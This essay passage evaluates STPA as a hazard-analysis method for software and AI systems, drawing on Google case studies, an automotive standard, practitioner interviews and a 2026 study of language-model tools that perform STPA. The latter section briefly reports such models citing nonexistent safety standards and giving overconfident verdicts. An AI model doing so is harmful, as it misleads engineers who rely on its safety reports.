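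The example shows how STPA can explain an outage in which software did what its designers intended. It is weaker evidence that STPA can find hazards in advance, because Google chose a case whose outcome it already knew. The program would not have changed the quota if it had received the correct usage figure, so the outage was caused by incorrect data rather than a wrong objective.

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a flaw that Google found before it caused any harm. Google Maps receives lists of closed roads from another organisation. The planned software would compare each new list with the previous one and send only the changes to the map. If a message closing 25th Street went missing, the street would still be on both the old list and the next one. The software would therefore find no change and never resend the message, so drivers would keep getting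 directions down a closed street.

The software's process model was wrong because it assumed that the map always matched the last list. The engineers remedied this by adding feedback from the map itself. Klein and colleagues put the engineering time at 26 hours, compared with a rough estimate of months if Google had found the flaw after launch.

This is evidence that STPA can find a design flaw in advance. But neither account has a comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the flaws Google's ordinary design reviews would have caught.

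The Maps analysis also took the software's objective for granted. Its stated goal was for Google Maps to contain the latest state of all closures reported by the other organisation, and its only hazard was that the map might differ from those reports. If that organisation forgot to report a flooded road, the map would match the reports and still send drivers onto that road. The listed losses included users' trust, which might have led an analyst to this problem, but the hazard as written doesn't cover it. Listing "inaccurate cost forecasts" as a loss for the health-care risk score has the same weakness, because it takes the goal of forecasting cost for granted.

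### The road-vehicle standard for hazards without faults

Carmakers have an international standard for accidents in which nothing breaks. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that remain when everything works, because the specification is incomplete, the technology has limits, or people misuse the vehicle in ways its makers could have foreseen. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems.

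The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers analyse the known hazardous scenarios and improve the design, then use varied tests and driving data to look for hazardous scenarios they hadn't thought of. They continue until the remaining risk meets criteria they have set.

| | ISO 21448 | STPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it is | A standard for developing and checking a vehicle function | A method of analysis |
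| Harm covered | Injury to people, involving road vehicles | Any loss that stakeholders name |
| Search for unknown hazards | Analysis, tests and driving data | Analysis of the control structure |
| When the work can stop | When the remaining risk meets set criteria | No rule based on the amount of risk |

STPA is compatible with the standard, and a carmaker can use it to do some of the analysis that the standard requires. The standard's nearest equivalent to a wrong objective is an incomplete specification. For example, developers might program an automated car to keep to the speed limit but forget to make it slow down in fog.

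Testing can expose this mistake because a collision is easy to see. The harm from the risk score was much less visible, and testing the score against cost did not reveal it. A search for unknown hazards therefore works only if someone has first named the loss and the tests measure it.

### What machine-learning practitioners thought in 2022

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), an early study of how STPA might fit into the AI industry, collected opinions and did not test the method's performance. Between June and August 2022, the lead researcher interviewed 30 people from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning: 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing FMEA with the example of a car tyre, and another five introducing STPA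 with the example of a new surgical technique. The participants then discussed each method for about ten minutes.

Many liked the structure of both methods because their own practices varied from project to project. They appreciated that STPA starts with stakeholders, values and losses, and that it considers a model together with the people and other systems around it. Some suggested treating design choices as possible unsafe control actions, which researchers later did.

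Participants had more trouble deciding where a control structure should end. Some asked how to draw one for ecological harm. Training a model uses electricity, but the resulting damage also depends on power companies, governments and many other users, and an AI company receives no feedback that isolates its own share. Participants also wondered how to handle a model with many uses or no defined use. One ethicist warned that an analyst has to simplify society to fit the diagram, "choosing proxies for social phenomena" that will be insufficient. An analyst using STPA can therefore rely on inadequate proxies, which is the kind of mistake the method is supposed to find.

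Others doubted that their employers would adopt either method. Companies rewarded product teams for launches, and one manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants said they would want concrete evidence that STPA worked before making such changes. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can be used to settle whether a technology should exist. An STPA of software that classifies people by gender might make it slightly safer without addressing objections to automating the task.

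These are first impressions from people who had never used the method, recorded before chat assistants became common. Later studies, such as the trials of the PHASE guideline and the Dutch mapping workshops, gave people more practice, but they don't show how many real hazards newcomers miss.

### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA is repetitive, so researchers increasingly give parts of it to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists common errors in these tools. A model may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist. It may write a constraint that nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe", or give a confident verdict without a second opinion. The surrounding software may not record which model and instructions produced each result.

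Their own tool is designed to prevent omissions. A language model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it does not apply. Automatic checks look for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. If any check finds an error, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason.

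The researchers applied STPA to tools of this kind, which is the source of the paper's term "meta-STPA". The analysis identified hazards, such as a report going out with unresolved errors, and led to eight rules for governing the tool. Those eight rules and 21 others on how to write an analysis make up what the researchers call the tool's constitution. They then had the tool analyse its own design and checked how many of the rules appeared in the result.

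| Models used | Rules for writing an analysis | Rules for governing the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger pair | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| Weaker pair | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The choice of model clearly matters, but these scores do not measure accuracy. A program searched the text for wording associated with each rule, so a sentence could match without being correct or useful. Giving the tool more rules did not steadily increase its score for the eight governance rules, and the version with no rules raised the most hazards about AI tools. The researchers also report that an earlier jump to a full score disappeared when they repeated the test with the randomness removed.

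A separate test gave the tool 20 adversarial prompts that had not been used to write the rules. The 21 rules about writing raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. This is good evidence that specific instructions improve the tool's behaviour, but not that the tool finds the hazards an expert would.

Filling in every entry also doesn't fix a bad list of losses. The model writes that list from a description of the system, so it could copy the losses from the stated objective, as a human analyst might. The user would then have to read hundreds of completed entries before noticing that losses were missing.

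### Different analysts, different results

Two teams may analyse the same system and find different hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* replies that others can inspect the teams' judgements, which is a reasonable but partial answer. For example, if an analyst leaves unequal treatment off the list of losses, a reader who doesn't already care about unequal treatment is unlikely to notice.

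Disagreement is also hard to measure. When Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses from different models, their first method reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. They switched to a score based on shared words:

similarity = words in both items / distinct words in either item,

with a match at 0.4 or above. Yet "patients with serious needs go without extra care" and "very ill people receive no additional help" have no words in common, so the score would be zero for what is plainly the same loss. A method that compares meanings found match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher. Any figure for agreement between analysts therefore depends heavily on how someone counts a match.

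An organisation can make use of the variation by asking two teams to work separately. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 36. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, a standard estimate of the total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40,

which suggests that both teams missed about four. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. Real teams share assumptions, however, so the true number of missed hazards is probably higher. Two teams from the risk score's manufacturer might both have accepted cost as the target, and their close agreement would then have been misleading. It would help more if the second team included patients or doctors.

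### No probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. A manager with 200 scenarios and money to address 20 might reasonably want that estimate, and a fault tree can help rank the events that contribute most to an accident.

Estimates of failure probability are often unreliable. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations get a false sense of control by multiplying the small failure probabilities of individual components, which sometimes come directly from the manufacturer. For example, two safeguards that each fail once in 100 uses should fail together once in 10,000 uses if their failures are independent, but they could fail together once in 100 if the same software error disables both.

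For some AI risks, analysts have almost no figures from which to calculate the risk. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considered estimating the probability that people lose control of an AI system, as analysts now do for cyberattacks. It rejected the idea because there is no established way to break the event into steps that analysts could quantify, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

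This defence is weaker for systems already in use. The audit of the risk score measured how much sicker Black patients were at each score, and a hospital could use such figures to decide what to fix first. Without data, analysts can still rank their responses, as Google's engineers do when they plot possible fixes by effort and impact. This also relies on judgement, but it avoids presenting a guess as a measured probability.

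### The cost in expert time

STPA takes time to learn as well as to carry out. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes the company's attempts to train its staff. Engineers found stories about spacecraft interesting but couldn't see how they applied to software. An early two-day workshop taught only control structures. Its seven participants each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to understand these systems well enough to give useful advice. A later three-day workshop covered the whole method. Registration filled within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most who came did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

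Google still relies on experts to join the teams that use STPA. It has responded with shorter tutorials and recorded lessons with homework. Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes efforts to adapt the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

Defenders reply that late repairs cost more. The Maps example supports this, as does the control structure of another Google system, which had only four boxes and immediately showed that one controller lacked information it needed. A small team without an expert could probably get much of the benefit from the early steps, which also matter most when the objective is wrong: listing the losses, drawing a simple control structure and asking what each controller cannot observe.

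### Mistaking a finished analysis for proof

A completed STPA can contain hundreds of numbered entries, each linked to a hazard, and someone might mistake it for proof that a system is safe. Kroll and colleagues warn that people can end up doing risk management for its own sake, in ways no longer connected to reducing risk. They also describe how Boeing, under business pressure, used a subsystem's success in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX. The two versions differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

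Kroll and colleagues direct this criticism at risk management in general and favour systems approaches like Leveson's. But STPA's supporters sometimes invite the same mistake. In their slides, Klein and colleagues call the method's output a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". The handbook makes the narrower claim that the categories of unsafe control action are "provably complete", but a busy executive may not notice the difference.

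The best defence is to make any errors in the analysis easy to find. Analysts can state which losses they left out, whom they consulted, and which assumptions would change the result if they were false. For the risk score, one such assumption would be that patients with equal needs have equal costs. Someone could have checked this against the hospital's records in an afternoon or two. A certificate marked "STPA complete" would not have given them a claim to check.

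### Can analysts find a wrong objective that nobody has pointed out?

None of these studies gave analysts a system with a wrong objective to see whether they would find it. The hidden accidents that Leveson and Thomas mention come closest to a blind test, but the handbook does not give their number or causes. Google found the flaw in Maps in advance, but it was a lack of feedback rather than a wrong objective.

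A fair test of STPA needs a system that is unfamiliar to the analyst. A new STPA of the health-care risk score would prove little, because anyone who wrote it today would probably know about the audit. The audit is so well known that language models' training data almost certainly includes accounts of it too.

Researchers could write two realistic versions of an AI system's design documents, one with a sound objective and one with a wrong objective. They would randomly assign teams to use STPA, use FMEA or simply discuss the design, give them equal time, and decide beforehand what counts as finding the problem. The sound version is essential because a team that always wrote "the objective may be wrong" would otherwise get a perfect score. If 16 of 20 STPA teams objected to the wrong objective and 14 of 20 objected to the sound one, the method would have done more to make teams suspicious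 than to help them tell a wrong objective from a sound one. Figures of 12 and 2 would be much better evidence for the method, even though fewer teams would have found the problem.

The same experiment could test which part of STPA helps teams find a wrong objective. Some teams would receive a list of losses copied from the system's objective, while others would interview people playing patients, doctors and managers and then write their own list. If only the second group found that the objective was wrong, organisations would have good reason to spend more time on interviews and less on filling in tables.
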